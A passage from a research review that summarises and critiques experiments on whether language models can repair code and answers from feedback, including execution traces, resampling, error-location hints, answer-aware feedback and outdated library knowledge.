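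Adnan and Kuhn first ran an ordinary repair loop, in which the model wrote a program and repaired it up to five times. They then used two methods to retry the tasks that still ended in an assertion failure. In resampling, the model wrote six new programs for each task. The trace method restarted the loop with a new program and, after an assertion failure on a visible test, gave the model its code with the values from the failed run written beside each line.

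| | BigCodeBench | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion failures, as a share of all failures left by the first loop | 79.0% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Failures tried again, all four models | 1,014 | 40 | 449 |
| Fixed by resampling | 227 (22.4%) | 20 (50.0%) | 29 (6.5%) |
| Fixed with a trace of one failed test | 299 (29.5%) | 21 (52.5%) | 22 (4.9%) |
| Fixed with traces of all failed tests | 261 (25.8%) | 18 (45.0%) | 20 (4.5%) |

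Assertion failures made up 79% to 100% of the failures that remained after the ordinary loop. This fits the earlier finding that models repair crashes more often than wrong answers, but it gives little information about how many of these failures came from false premises.

Traces had a clear advantage only on BigCodeBench. Their repair rate there is 29.5% (299 repairs) in the paper's results table but 26.7% in its abstract, so the lead over resampling is either 7.1 or 4.3 points. On HumanEval the methods differed by one task out of 40. On LiveCodeBench resampling fixed slightly more, though the difference could easily be chance.

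Even the BigCodeBench result doesn't isolate the effect of the trace, because Adnan and Kuhn didn't run the ordinary loop a second time on the same tasks. A second run would also have started with a new first program and solved some of the tasks, so part of the advantage may come from ordinary repair. They also ran each configuration only once.

The trace seemed to change how the models responded. The share of repairs that resubmitted the same code fell from 28% to 8% on BigCodeBench and from 23% to 6% on HumanEval. Some of this drop probably comes from how the tasks were chosen. The higher figures describe runs in which every program had failed, and a model that keeps resubmitting the same code is bound to end up in that group. But the share of repairs that made more tests pass also rose, from 13% to 17% on BigCodeBench and from 12% to 24% on HumanEval.

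The advantage of traces over resampling on BigCodeBench grew with model size. Resampling fixed 26.2% of the remaining failures for the smallest model but only 15.9% for the largest, while a single trace fixed 27% to 33% at every size. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program again unless feedback gives it new information. Firmly held false beliefs would produce this pattern, but so would harder remaining tasks, since the larger models had already solved the easier ones.

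Hidden tests were one obstacle on LiveCodeBench. After the ordinary loop, 27.8% of the remaining programs already passed every visible test, which left no failed run to trace. But the trace method also made little progress on the visible tests, raising the share of programs that passed them all from 27.8% to only 28.5%.

Adnan and Kuhn take this as support for their hypothesis that traces don't help when the model has chosen the wrong algorithm or misread the task. They consider these errors more common than coding slips on competition problems. The support is only indirect, because they didn't label the causes of the failures, and a trace might also fail to help with a coding slip in a long and difficult algorithm.

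### Repair works best where resampling would too

Most of these controlled experiments used small or old models. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) studied repair loops with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two released in late 2025. Each model wrote five initial programs per task, in Python or Java, across four benchmarks, then tried to repair the ones that failed.

The model first wrote five programs for each task. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the other four had passed than if all five had failed. The other programs' success also predicted recovery much better (a correlation of 0.71) than the share of tests the failed program had passed (0.31). A program can therefore be close to passing and still be hard to repair if the model can't otherwise solve the task.

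The loops therefore recovered mostly on tasks that the model could already solve some of the time, where resampling would also have had a good chance. The factor of 36 doesn't measure how much feedback adds to resampling, since both work better on easy tasks. But it shows why a high repair rate can be misleading. If most of the repaired programs came from tasks with another passing sample, generating a few new programs may have worked about as well as the loop.

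These larger models also often repeated themselves. Among the runs that never recovered, about 38% produced the same wrong program for ten attempts when the model received only a critique, and about 49% did so when it received the full history of its attempts. The full history didn't improve recovery overall, and it lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 points on the competition-level problems in APPS. More than half of the total improvement in tests passed came at the first repair.

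Anchoring on the failed code could explain the repetition, but so could a false belief that leads the model to write the same program every time. Sampling new programs without showing the model the failed one can help distinguish the two. If the new programs differ from the failed one and sometimes pass, discarding the old code is a sensible remedy. It won't help if they keep resting on the same false assumption.

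## Experiments with informed feedback that names the error

Researchers can test whether a model can use information that resampling can't provide by having someone who knows the right answer write the feedback. Most such experiments use questions or short texts instead of programs, because that makes it easier to control how much of the answer the feedback reveals.

### Showing the model where it went wrong

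An early experiment gave the model only the location of its mistake. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, except in one task, where software did. Of the models asked to find that step themselves, GPT-4 did best, but its answer matched the annotation in only 53% of cases.

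Tyen and colleagues then used the annotated locations to correct the solutions. They cut each solution off just before the wrong step, had PaLM 2 rewrite that step until it differed from the original, and let the model finish the solution. For comparison, they did the same from a randomly chosen step. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right.

| Task | True location | Random location |
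|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Restarting at a random step is a kind of resampling, so the difference between the columns is roughly the benefit of knowing where the error is. Restarting at the error's true location corrected 1.7 to 3.5 times as many answers as restarting at a random step. In Li's experiment, hints about the location hurt two of three models, but the models wrote those hints themselves.

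The paper's title somewhat overstates the result, since 56% to 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The puzzles also contain everything needed to solve them, so rewriting a step can be enough to correct it. But a model working from the premise that every fourth year is a leap year could rewrite the faulty line many times without arriving at the rule for century years.

### Ten rounds of feedback with the answer in view

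*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback written by a model with access to the correct answer. One model, the solver, answers a question. If the answer is wrong, the feedback writer receives that answer, the correct answer and, if the benchmark has one, a worked solution. The solver then tries again with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in its prompt. This continues for up to ten rounds.

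The study compared three grades of feedback. The lowest was the verdict "The answer is wrong!" In the middle grade, the solver wrote feedback on its own answer after seeing the correct one. In the highest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback. For both kinds of written feedback, the instructions were to identify the wrong steps or explain how to reach the correct answer, without revealing that answer.

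Software replaced the answer with "[masked]" in case the feedback writer revealed it anyway. For multiple-choice questions it masked the letter of the right option, and for trivia questions it masked every listed form of the answer. In mathematics it masked the final number but usually left the working visible.

The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking). All are now well behind the leading models. The nine tasks included competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA), general multiple-choice exams (MMLU and the harder MMLU Pro), and factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA).

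Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target, which was the accuracy expected of a model that used all the feedback. Even the best models finished 15% to 25% short of the target on AIME and 3% to 8% short on GPQA. The solvers also levelled off below the target on TriviaQA and PopQA, which mostly test factual recall.

More informative feedback helped. With GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, compared with 46.7% when it received only verdicts. On GPQA, the figures were 96.5% and 85.9%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference there is eight problems, but the other two Llama models improved by similar amounts or more.

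### Unsolved cases and the target accuracy

Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, read the attempts and feedback to find out why some questions remained unsolved. The table shows the causes it assigned for Claude 3.7 without extended thinking.

| Task | Resistance to feedback | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
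| GPQA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With extended thinking, the share labelled as resistance was 71.7% on TriviaQA and 62.8% on MMLU Pro. Some of these percentages rest on very few cases. For example, the 85.7% resistance with extended thinking on GPQA fits six cases out of seven. The TriviaQA row is more reliable, because its percentages fit 55, 19 and 2 cases out of 76.

In a quarter of the unsolved TriviaQA cases, the feedback was poor even though its writer knew the answer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found a similar weakness in mathematics, where models struggled to locate the errors in students' solutions even when given a correct solution.

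The target accuracy seems to depend on these labels. The paper defines it in words, as the accuracy of an ideal model that successfully uses all the feedback, and gives no formula. The most natural reading is that the ideal model would solve every question the real one solved, plus every unsolved question where the fault lay in resistance:

target = A + (1 − A) × r

Here A is the final accuracy and r is the share of unsolved questions labelled as resistance. A solver with A = 80% and r = 72% would have a target of 94.4%. This reading fits a footnote in the paper, according to which poor feedback on one of the arithmetic tasks lowers the target.

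If that is how the target works, the distance between a model and its target is the share of all questions labelled as resistance, so any mistake in the labels makes that distance wrong too. Suppose a solver names the wrong author of a novel, is told the answer is wrong, and names another wrong author. A reader can see that the solver failed, but not whether it ever knew the right name. Two human annotators checked 50 errors per task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time, but they couldn't see what the solver knew either. If half of the resistance in the example above were missing knowledge, the target would fall from 94.4% to 87.2%.

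### How much masking explains

Masking turns much of this feedback into naming feedback. On TriviaQA and PopQA, the writer had only the final answer, and the software removed it from the message. The solver learned that its answer was wrong and perhaps received a few clues. If it didn't know the fact, it could only guess again, and calling that resistance seems misleading. Of the four steps to a corrected premise, the feedback helped the solver notice and diagnose the error, but the solver still had to find the right premise in its stored knowledge.

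Some of the paper's results support this objection. Jiang and colleagues generated 100 answers per question with Llama 3.3 to measure how often it was right without feedback. The questions it got right more often without feedback were also the ones it got right more often after feedback. We would expect this if success depended on stored knowledge, although the size of the improvement followed no consistent pattern.

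The three Llama models also failed on different questions. All three failed on only 14 of the 105 TriviaQA questions that at least one of them left unsolved. This could be due to different gaps in their knowledge or to luck.

Other results count against the objection. Jiang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate how familiar Llama 3.3 would be with the subjects and answers in PopQA. If missing facts were the main obstacle, obscure answers should have been harder to correct, but accuracy showed no clear relationship with popularity. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that page views are a rough measure of what a model knows. The masking on PopQA may also have been incomplete, because it relied on the benchmark's list of answers, which includes so few forms of each answer that a language model had to do the grading.

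The multiple-choice results are harder to explain by missing knowledge. Each GPQA question has four options, and the prompt includes the options the solver has already tried. A model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt, whatever it knew about science. Llama 4 Maverick reached only 85.9% after ten rounds of verdicts. Guessing blindly ten times, with repeats allowed, would give

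1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

Maverick must therefore have kept choosing options that the feedback had ruled out. Jiang and colleagues observed more generally that models often return to the same one or two options.

In one example, an MMLU question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat. The feedback explained that linking the revolution to wheat was the mistake and recommended looking for the crop that came first, but Scout chose wheat again. Wheat may be correct, since a standard account of this revolution, also called the Green Revolution, begins with Norman Borlaug's wheat. Some benchmark answers are wrong, and a model that keeps its own answer in such a case will be counted as resistant to feedback.

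Missing facts can't explain the arithmetic results either. One task was to multiply five-digit numbers in base 16. The feedback left the partial products visible and masked only the final sum, yet no model exceeded 20% after ten rounds. The models presumably knew what base 16 was but couldn't do the remaining calculation reliably. Both versions of Claude came close to 100% on ordinary decimal multiplication.

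So the objection probably explains part of the shortfall on TriviaQA and PopQA, but not the repeated choices on GPQA or the failures in arithmetic. The paper doesn't report a run with the answers unmasked, which would show how large that part is. If accuracy on the factual questions rose to nearly 100% in such a run, missing knowledge would be the likely cause of most failures under masking.

### Other explanations for the plateau

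Jiang and colleagues tested several other causes, including the model's confidence. A confident model might be less likely to change its answer, so they measured the average probability it gave to the words of its first answer. This predicted whether the first answer was right but not how much the model improved. The measure is imperfect because a model can give high probability to its wording without having high confidence in the claim.

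Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, even though it started with lower accuracy on six-digit problems (0.9% versus 2.2%), so longer calculations were not necessarily harder to correct.

They also tried to stop the models from repeating themselves. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, did little by itself. A stronger method was to generate 25 answers in each round, discard any the model had already tried, and pick one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, but not to the target.

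The solver still got some four-option questions wrong after ten rounds. If its 25 answers had included a new option every round, it would soon have tried all four. In some rounds, then, all 25 answers must have repeated options it had already tried. This suggests a very firm belief, and it resembles the repair loops in which models resubmitted the same wrong program up to ten times.

### Verdicts, naming and supplying compared

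*Feedback Friction* doesn't include feedback that states the right answer, so it can't show how much more such feedback would achieve. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) made that comparison in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 500 difficult requests about subjects such as software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then planted errors in the answers by swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing one name with another, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, it changed an instruction to import the pandas library so that it named numpy instead.

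For each planted error, Gemini also wrote three simulated user messages. One explained how to fix the error, one only pointed out the problem, and one only said that the answer was wrong. These correspond closely to supplying feedback, naming feedback and a verdict. Two models then revised the faulty answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, judged whether they had fixed the error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
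|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Verdict | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Points out the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Every condition allowed one revision, so the extra attempt alone doesn't explain the differences. For Qwen, the smaller model, pointing out the problem produced about half the improvement of the full explanation (16.7 of 31.6 points). For Gemini, it produced about 70% (6.5 of 9.3 points). This fits the prediction that feedback naming the wrong premise comes closer to matching feedback that supplies the right one when the model already knows the right premise.

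The comparison for Gemini is less exact than it looks, because its figures for no feedback and full explanations match those for all 2,000 faulty answers, while each weaker kind of feedback was tested on only 400. Gemini had also inserted the errors itself, which may have made them easier for it to spot.

A more serious limitation is that the mistakes were planted, not made by the models themselves. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 86.3% of them without being told that anything was wrong, so most of the planted claims evidently didn't mislead it. A model that has mistakenly chosen numpy itself may respond differently when told that it's the wrong library.

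Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations. On these, the share of resolved issues rose with feedback from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. On the full set of planted errors, it rose from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen.

The figures from real conversations are weaker evidence. The judge agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), but kappa was only 0.24 on real conversations. The judge also had no correct answer to compare with, and judged whether the revision had addressed the user's message, which a revision can do by replacing one false claim with another. Real users sometimes include the correction and sometimes don't, so these figures mix feedback that only names the error with feedback that also supplies the correction.

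The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had particular trouble with errors that a model could fix only with help. In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash removed the planted error only when it had feedback. When the judge compared the revisions made with and without feedback side by side, it preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that the judge, like Gemini 3 Flash, lacked information that the feedback contained. Style also seems to have influenced the judge, because revisions made without feedback changed tone and formatting more. A model may therefore be a poor judge of a false-premise repair it could not have made itself.

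### Complete and correct reports

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can act on feedback that supplies everything it needs, using requirements that software can check perfectly. For example, a model might have to write a paragraph of exactly 120 words that includes certain phrases. If its draft has 112 words, the feedback includes the current and required word counts, an instruction to add eight words and a list of any missing phrases. The model has up to eight revisions to produce a draft that meets every requirement.

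The experiment tested 19 models on three families of 480 cases each. One family required an exact length, another required specified words in specified places, and the third required a certain number of sentences along with other limits, such as forbidden words. Average success ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%.

| Model | Exact length | Specified words | Sentence limits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
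| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

These rates include drafts that were right from the start, so part of the difference could come from better first drafts. To check, the researchers had several models revise the same drafts. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B both revised GLM's drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM in 8.3%. The two models are about the same size and received the same kind of report, so the difference must come from how they respond to the reports.

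Some models barely responded. In a separate test of single revisions, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero words for requests ranging from ten words fewer to twenty more. Failed runs often returned to an earlier draft word for word. This repetition resembles anchoring on failed code, and success became much less likely once it occurred. Removing the earlier conversation from the prompt affected how often models stopped repeating themselves, but it didn't reliably raise final success.

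Training can change these responses, though not always in the desired direction. Llama 3.1 8B hardly shortened its text for a range of deletion requests before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning largely removed that problem. For Qwen3 8B, tuning led to fewer revisions that made the error larger but more that left the length unchanged. *Feedback Friction* proposes training as the most promising remedy for resistance to feedback, but Jiang, Zhang and colleagues didn't test it because of the cost.

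The results of the two best models are strong evidence against a general inability to act on correct feedback, at least when it concerns the form of a text. The plateaus of Claude 3.7 and the Llama models can't be assumed to apply to these two. But adding eight words to a paragraph doesn't require giving up a belief or recalling a fact, so the results don't show how the same two models would respond if told that a premise is false.

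### Review comments written with the solution

The closest equivalent for code is the comparison of feedback types by Dai and colleagues. Five models had one chance to repair each of 572 faulty programs. GPT-4o mini wrote the review comments, with or without seeing the correct program. The table shows the average share of programs repaired.

| Feedback | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench Verified | All |
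|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 79.6% | 36.1% | 43.5% | 53.1% |
| Test results | 85.9% | 40.4% | 47.6% | 57.9% |
| Comment without the solution | 72.1% | 30.9% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Comment with the solution | 89.0% | 41.1% | 58.4% | 62.9% |

CoderEval contains functions from real software projects, and the SWE-bench tasks are real bugs that can be fixed by changing a single function. On all three benchmarks, the most useful of the four kinds of feedback was a comment written with access to the solution. Comments written without that access were less useful overall than simply saying whether the code was correct. Apparently a plausible but wrong explanation can mislead the model and leave it worse off than no explanation. This is consistent with the experiment by Olausson and colleagues, in which accurate human explanations had an advantage.

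On CoderEval, comments written with access to the solution beat test results by less than one point. More rounds helped, but averaged over the five models, only 51% of programs passed after three rounds of such comments, compared with 40% after three verdicts. Nothing was masked, so the reviewer could have revealed everything needed for the repair. But the reviewer, GPT-4o mini, was weak by current standards, and the paper doesn't report how many of its comments stated the right premise.

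Most of the faults also did not come from the model doing the repair. For HumanEval and CoderEval, Dai and colleagues changed operators and values in correct programs, asked GPT-4o mini to plant subtle mistakes, or collected incorrect programs that GPT-4o mini had written. The SWE-bench bugs came from human programmers. As with planted errors in chat answers, these tests measure how well a model repairs a fault that someone explains to it. The model may never have held the false belief behind the fault, if there was one.

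### Repairing the reasoning before the code

A premise is often easier to find in a model's reasoning than in its code. *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) examined the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o1 produced before writing programs. In one task, a function had to convert fragments of file paths into search patterns but leave existing patterns unchanged. A model assumed that every existing pattern contains a special character such as `*` or `?`. The task's example of an existing pattern, `pp:root/somedir`, contains neither, so the program would have altered it.

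Zhang and colleagues attributed about 54% of the problems they found to prompts that were unclear or left out necessary information, and about 40% to faulty reasoning, which they then tried to repair. Simple feedback stated only that the model's steps had problems. Error-type feedback added general descriptions of possible problems, such as a conflict with the requirements. Detailed feedback described the actual error. After each repair, the model wrote one new program. The table gives the pass rates on CoderEval.

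| Feedback on the reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.7% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Error type | 2.2% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Detailed | 4.4% | 7.4% | 3.9% |

On 111 requests for new features in real projects, no program passed after simple feedback, and detailed feedback raised the pass rate to between 1.0% and 2.8%. More detail generally helped, but most repairs failed even when the feedback described the error.

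The percentages probably understate the repair rate. They appear to be shares of all 230 CoderEval tasks, since they closely match whole numbers of tasks (17 of 230 is 7.4%), but only failures caused by faulty reasoning were eligible. The paper's breakdown of causes implies roughly 50 to 60 such failures per model. On that estimate, detailed feedback led to a passing program in about a third of the eligible cases for Gemini and about 15% for the other two models. The experiment did not include fresh attempts without feedback, which might have fixed some of these cases too.

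Detailed feedback could also name a wrong premise without supplying the right one. For the search patterns, a reviewer could explain that some patterns contain no special character, or could add that a prefix such as `pp:` identifies them. The results don't separate these two kinds of feedback or show how many failures remained because the model's code didn't follow the corrected reasoning. Even when the original reasoning was sound, 18.5% of the programs were wrong.

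### Hints about single lines

Yao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, gave models a hint about which line to change. A small, separately trained model ranks the lines of a failed program by how suspicious they look, based partly on how uncertain the code-writing model was when it produced them. The repair prompt combines the most suspicious line with the test results. The small model isn't given the solution, so its hints are predictions. In a sample of 100 failed programs, its top-ranked line was the faulty one 67% of the time.

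Yao and colleagues removed each part of the feedback in turn to see what it contributed. These are GPT-4o mini's pass rates with one candidate repair per round and up to five rounds.

| Feedback | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| Suspicious line only | 50.9% | 50.4% |
| Both | 54.9% | 58.5% |

Adding the suspicious line to the test results raised scores by between four and five points on each benchmark. Pointing to a line seems to help even when it is the wrong line a third of the time.

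A larger version tries ten suspicious lines in each round and keeps the best candidate. Averaged over five models, it beat resampling, which keeps the best of ten fresh programs, by 4.1 points on LiveCodeBench and 16.8 points on BigCodeBench. For Qwen3 8B on LiveCodeBench, however, resampling did slightly better. The larger version used only about 12% more text per task than resampling on LiveCodeBench, but that average includes tasks it solved early. On a difficult task it could write up to 50 repairs, while resampling always stopped at ten programs, so some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts.

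Yao and colleagues also inspected 418 programs that were still wrong at the end. In 253 cases, the model had failed to find the necessary reasoning or algorithm, and in 77 it had failed to track a complex state. In the other 88 (21%), it had misread the task. For example, one task was about merging whole bags of stones, but the program used a standard method for choosing subsets of numbers. Yao and colleagues consider such errors hard to fix when the feedback gives only their location. Each line may be a correct part of the wrong method, so pointing to one line doesn't show that the program solves a different problem.

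## Experiments on false beliefs about software

Software libraries, the collections of ready-made functions that programs call, keep changing after a model is trained. A new version may add functions, remove them or change their arguments. Some of what the model learned is then out of date, and the library's documentation contains the correct premises. Researchers can therefore study false beliefs that a model probably holds, instead of planted errors.

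### Stored knowledge against the prompt

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, used to include the function `scipy.histogram`, which counts how many values fall into each of a series of ranges. Its developers removed the function and told users to call `numpy.histogram`, from the related library NumPy, instead. If a model was trained before the removal, its training data probably included working code that calls the old function. If the model's code calls `scipy.histogram` today, the program crashes with a message that SciPy has no such function. This message serves as naming feedback.

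A prompt that explains the change supplies the right premise but contradicts what the model learned in training, which researchers call a context-memory conflict. The model should then have only the last of the four steps to a corrected premise left, which is to write code that follows the new rule. It can still fail by calling the old function, or by calling the new one as if it worked like the old one.

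### 270 changes to Python libraries

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow such explanations. They used the release notes of eight popular Python libraries, limited to versions released after December 2023. The training data of their 11 models ended before then. GPT-5 mini extracted the changes, and two of the researchers checked each one. In 45 of the final 270 changes, the developers removed a function or marked it for removal and recommended a replacement. They modified a function in 128 and added one in 97.

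The models were GPT-4o mini and ten open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, all well behind current ones. Each had to write a short example that used the changed function. The prompt contained a brief description of the change, either alone or with the function's full documentation. GPT-5 mini judged whether each program at least tried to adopt the change, and it agreed with human labels on 91.4% of 1,000 sampled programs. The researchers then ran the programs that had adopted the change, using the library version that introduced it.

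The table averages the 11 models' results. The run rates cover only programs that adopted the change.

| Change | Adopted, description only | Adopted, with documentation | Ran, description only | Ran, with documentation | Ran, with documentation and self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed or deprecated (45) | 59.2% | 94.8% | 45.7% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| Modified (128) | 76.9% | 87.1% | 44.4% | 58.2% | 67.9% |
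| New (97) | 88.0% | 96.7% | 37.5% | 63.7% | 74.8% |
| Average of the three | 74.6% | 92.9% | 42.6% | 66.4% | 73.9% |

The brief description was often not enough to make a model adopt the recommended replacement, even when it named the replacement, as the note about `scipy.histogram` does. With only the description, GPT-4o mini adopted 89% of the replacements, but CodeLlama 13B adopted 16%. With the documentation, both adopted nearly all of them.

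Modified functions had the lowest run rate once the models had the documentation. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts more strongly with stored knowledge than a new name does. CodeLlama 13B accounts for part of the low average, since its run rate on modified functions fell from 42% to 14% when it received the documentation. Without that model, the average would be about 63%, close to the figure for new functions. Conflict with stored knowledge can't explain the failures on new functions, because a model can't hold an outdated belief about a function that didn't exist when it was trained.

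The self-reflection prompt instructed the model to reason step by step, write the program and then check it for errors, including leftover uses of the old function and invented arguments. If a check failed, the model had to write the program again. The 11.33% improvement in run rate that the paper reports is relative. The absolute gain was 7.5 percentage points, of which step-by-step reasoning alone contributed about 1.5.

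This gain is consistent with the poor record of intrinsic self-correction, because here the model could compare its program with documentation in the prompt and didn't have to rely on stored knowledge alone. A review of the one-line leap-year function would also go better with the calendar rule beside it.

### Why the failures persisted

Even with documentation and self-reflection, about a third of the 2,970 programs written by the 11 models failed. Of these, 195 didn't adopt the change and 781 adopted it but didn't run. GPT-5 mini sorted these failures by cause, and the researchers agreed with 45 of the 50 labels they checked.

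Among the 195 programs that didn't adopt the change, 16.4% used only the old function and 12.3% mixed old and new. So about 56 programs, or 2% of the total, clearly returned to a function the prompt had ruled out. The most common failure, at 42.1%, was to leave out the required change. In one example, GPT-4o mini had to use NumPy's new function `unique_values`. It called the older `np.unique` instead and used `unique_values` as the name of a variable.

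Of the 781 programs that adopted the change but didn't run, 47.9% failed for reasons unrelated to it, such as syntax errors. Another 26.6% passed the wrong arguments, and 16% relied on behaviour that the function doesn't have. Some of these faults may come from outdated knowledge, but others look like slips. For example, one program specified a SciPy integration rule called `genz-malek`, which Ashik and colleagues classify as a hallucination. SciPy has a rule called `genz-malik`, so the fault may be a single wrong letter.

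The paper concludes that outdated patterns persist even when the prompt contains the new specification. Some programs do show this, but the breakdown suggests that these old, fairly small models more often had trouble using an unfamiliar function correctly. The run rate may also overstate success, since a program can run and still return the wrong result.

### Told that a function is gone

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) created conflicts artificially, which let them compare naming a false premise with supplying a replacement. They asked three Llama 3 models to solve short Python tasks and noted which functions each solution used. They then repeated each task, telling the model that one of those functions no longer existed. In another condition, they also told it that a new function with the prefix `new_` did exactly the same thing.

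The models usually kept using the function they had been told was gone. When given no replacement, the 8-billion-parameter model still used it in 83% of its programs and the 1-billion-parameter model in 95%. Being told the function was gone should have been enough for many of these tasks, because a Python programmer can often replace a built-in function with a few lines of ordinary code.

Bae and colleagues conclude that mentioning a replacement may make models less successful. However, they count a program that uses neither the old function nor its replacement as following the prompt in the first condition, but put it in a separate category in the second. The table regroups their figures to count every program that avoids the old function.

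| Model | Avoided it, told only of the removal | Avoided it and passed the tests | Avoided it, given a replacement | Avoided it and passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 5.1% | 1.3% | 12.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 15.6% | 11.1% | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 17.4% | 14.1% | 34.1% | 19.2% |

Counted this way, supplying a replacement made all three models more likely to drop the old function. It also made the smallest and largest models write correct programs more often, but the middle one slightly less often. The 8-billion-parameter model used both the old and the new function in 14% of its programs, and none of those was correct.

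These results probably exaggerate how often models fail to adjust to real changes. Python hadn't removed any of these functions, so a model that kept using them was correct about the language, even though it didn't follow the instructions. The claims about operators were even less plausible, and the largest model ignored 89% of them.

Bae and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether an answer would follow stored knowledge or the prompt. When they trained the probe on factual questions and tested it on code, its accuracy reached 80.65% in one layer of the largest model but was close to 50%, the same as guessing, in most other layers. Using such a probe on code would therefore require knowing which layer to read.

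Changing the model's behaviour was harder. The researchers shifted the model's internal activity in the direction that the probe associated with one source of knowledge or the other. With probes trained on factual questions, this changed which source the largest model used in 12.6% of the code cases. Shifts towards the prompt, the useful direction for repair, succeeded only 9.2% of the time.

### Error messages on version-specific tasks

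The evidence so far suggests that models struggle with changed functions even when the prompt explains the change. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) found in *GitChameleon 2.0* that ordinary error messages could help a great deal. Their benchmark has 328 Python problems, each requiring a particular version of one of 26 libraries. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. A typical false premise here is that the required version works like another version the model also knows.

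Each problem has a short visible test, which provides the feedback, and a larger set of hidden tests for scoring. When the first program failed, the model received the error from the visible test along with its own explanation of the code, and tried again. The table also gives the share of programs that called all the library functions in the reference solution.

| Model | Hidden tests passed, first program | Hidden tests passed, after feedback | Reference functions used, first program | Reference functions used, after feedback |
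|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 30.2% | 52.1% | 39.7% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.8% | 67.7% | 43.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 63.4% | 46.8% | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.2% | 70.4% | 43.8% | 49.4% |

The models also improved on features that a library had introduced in a specific version, the hardest kind of change. Success on these rose from 25–50% to 50–65%, depending on the model. Most of the reference solutions involve very little logic, so these are large improvements on problems that mostly test knowledge of a library.

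Whether this counts as repair from feedback that names a wrong premise depends on what the error messages revealed. In one problem, GPT-4o mini had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the Seaborn library and used an outdated argument, `bw`. The test rejected the program with the message "bw parameter should not be used. Use bw_method and bw_adjust instead." This message included the correction, so the model no longer needed to know it.

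In another case, GPT-4.5's code assumed that SciPy's `expm` function, which computes the exponential of a matrix, would accept a whole batch of matrices at once. The required version didn't, and the program crashed with the message "expected a square matrix". The model then applied the function to each matrix separately, and the code passed. The message contradicted the premise without suggesting an alternative, but the model could already write a loop.

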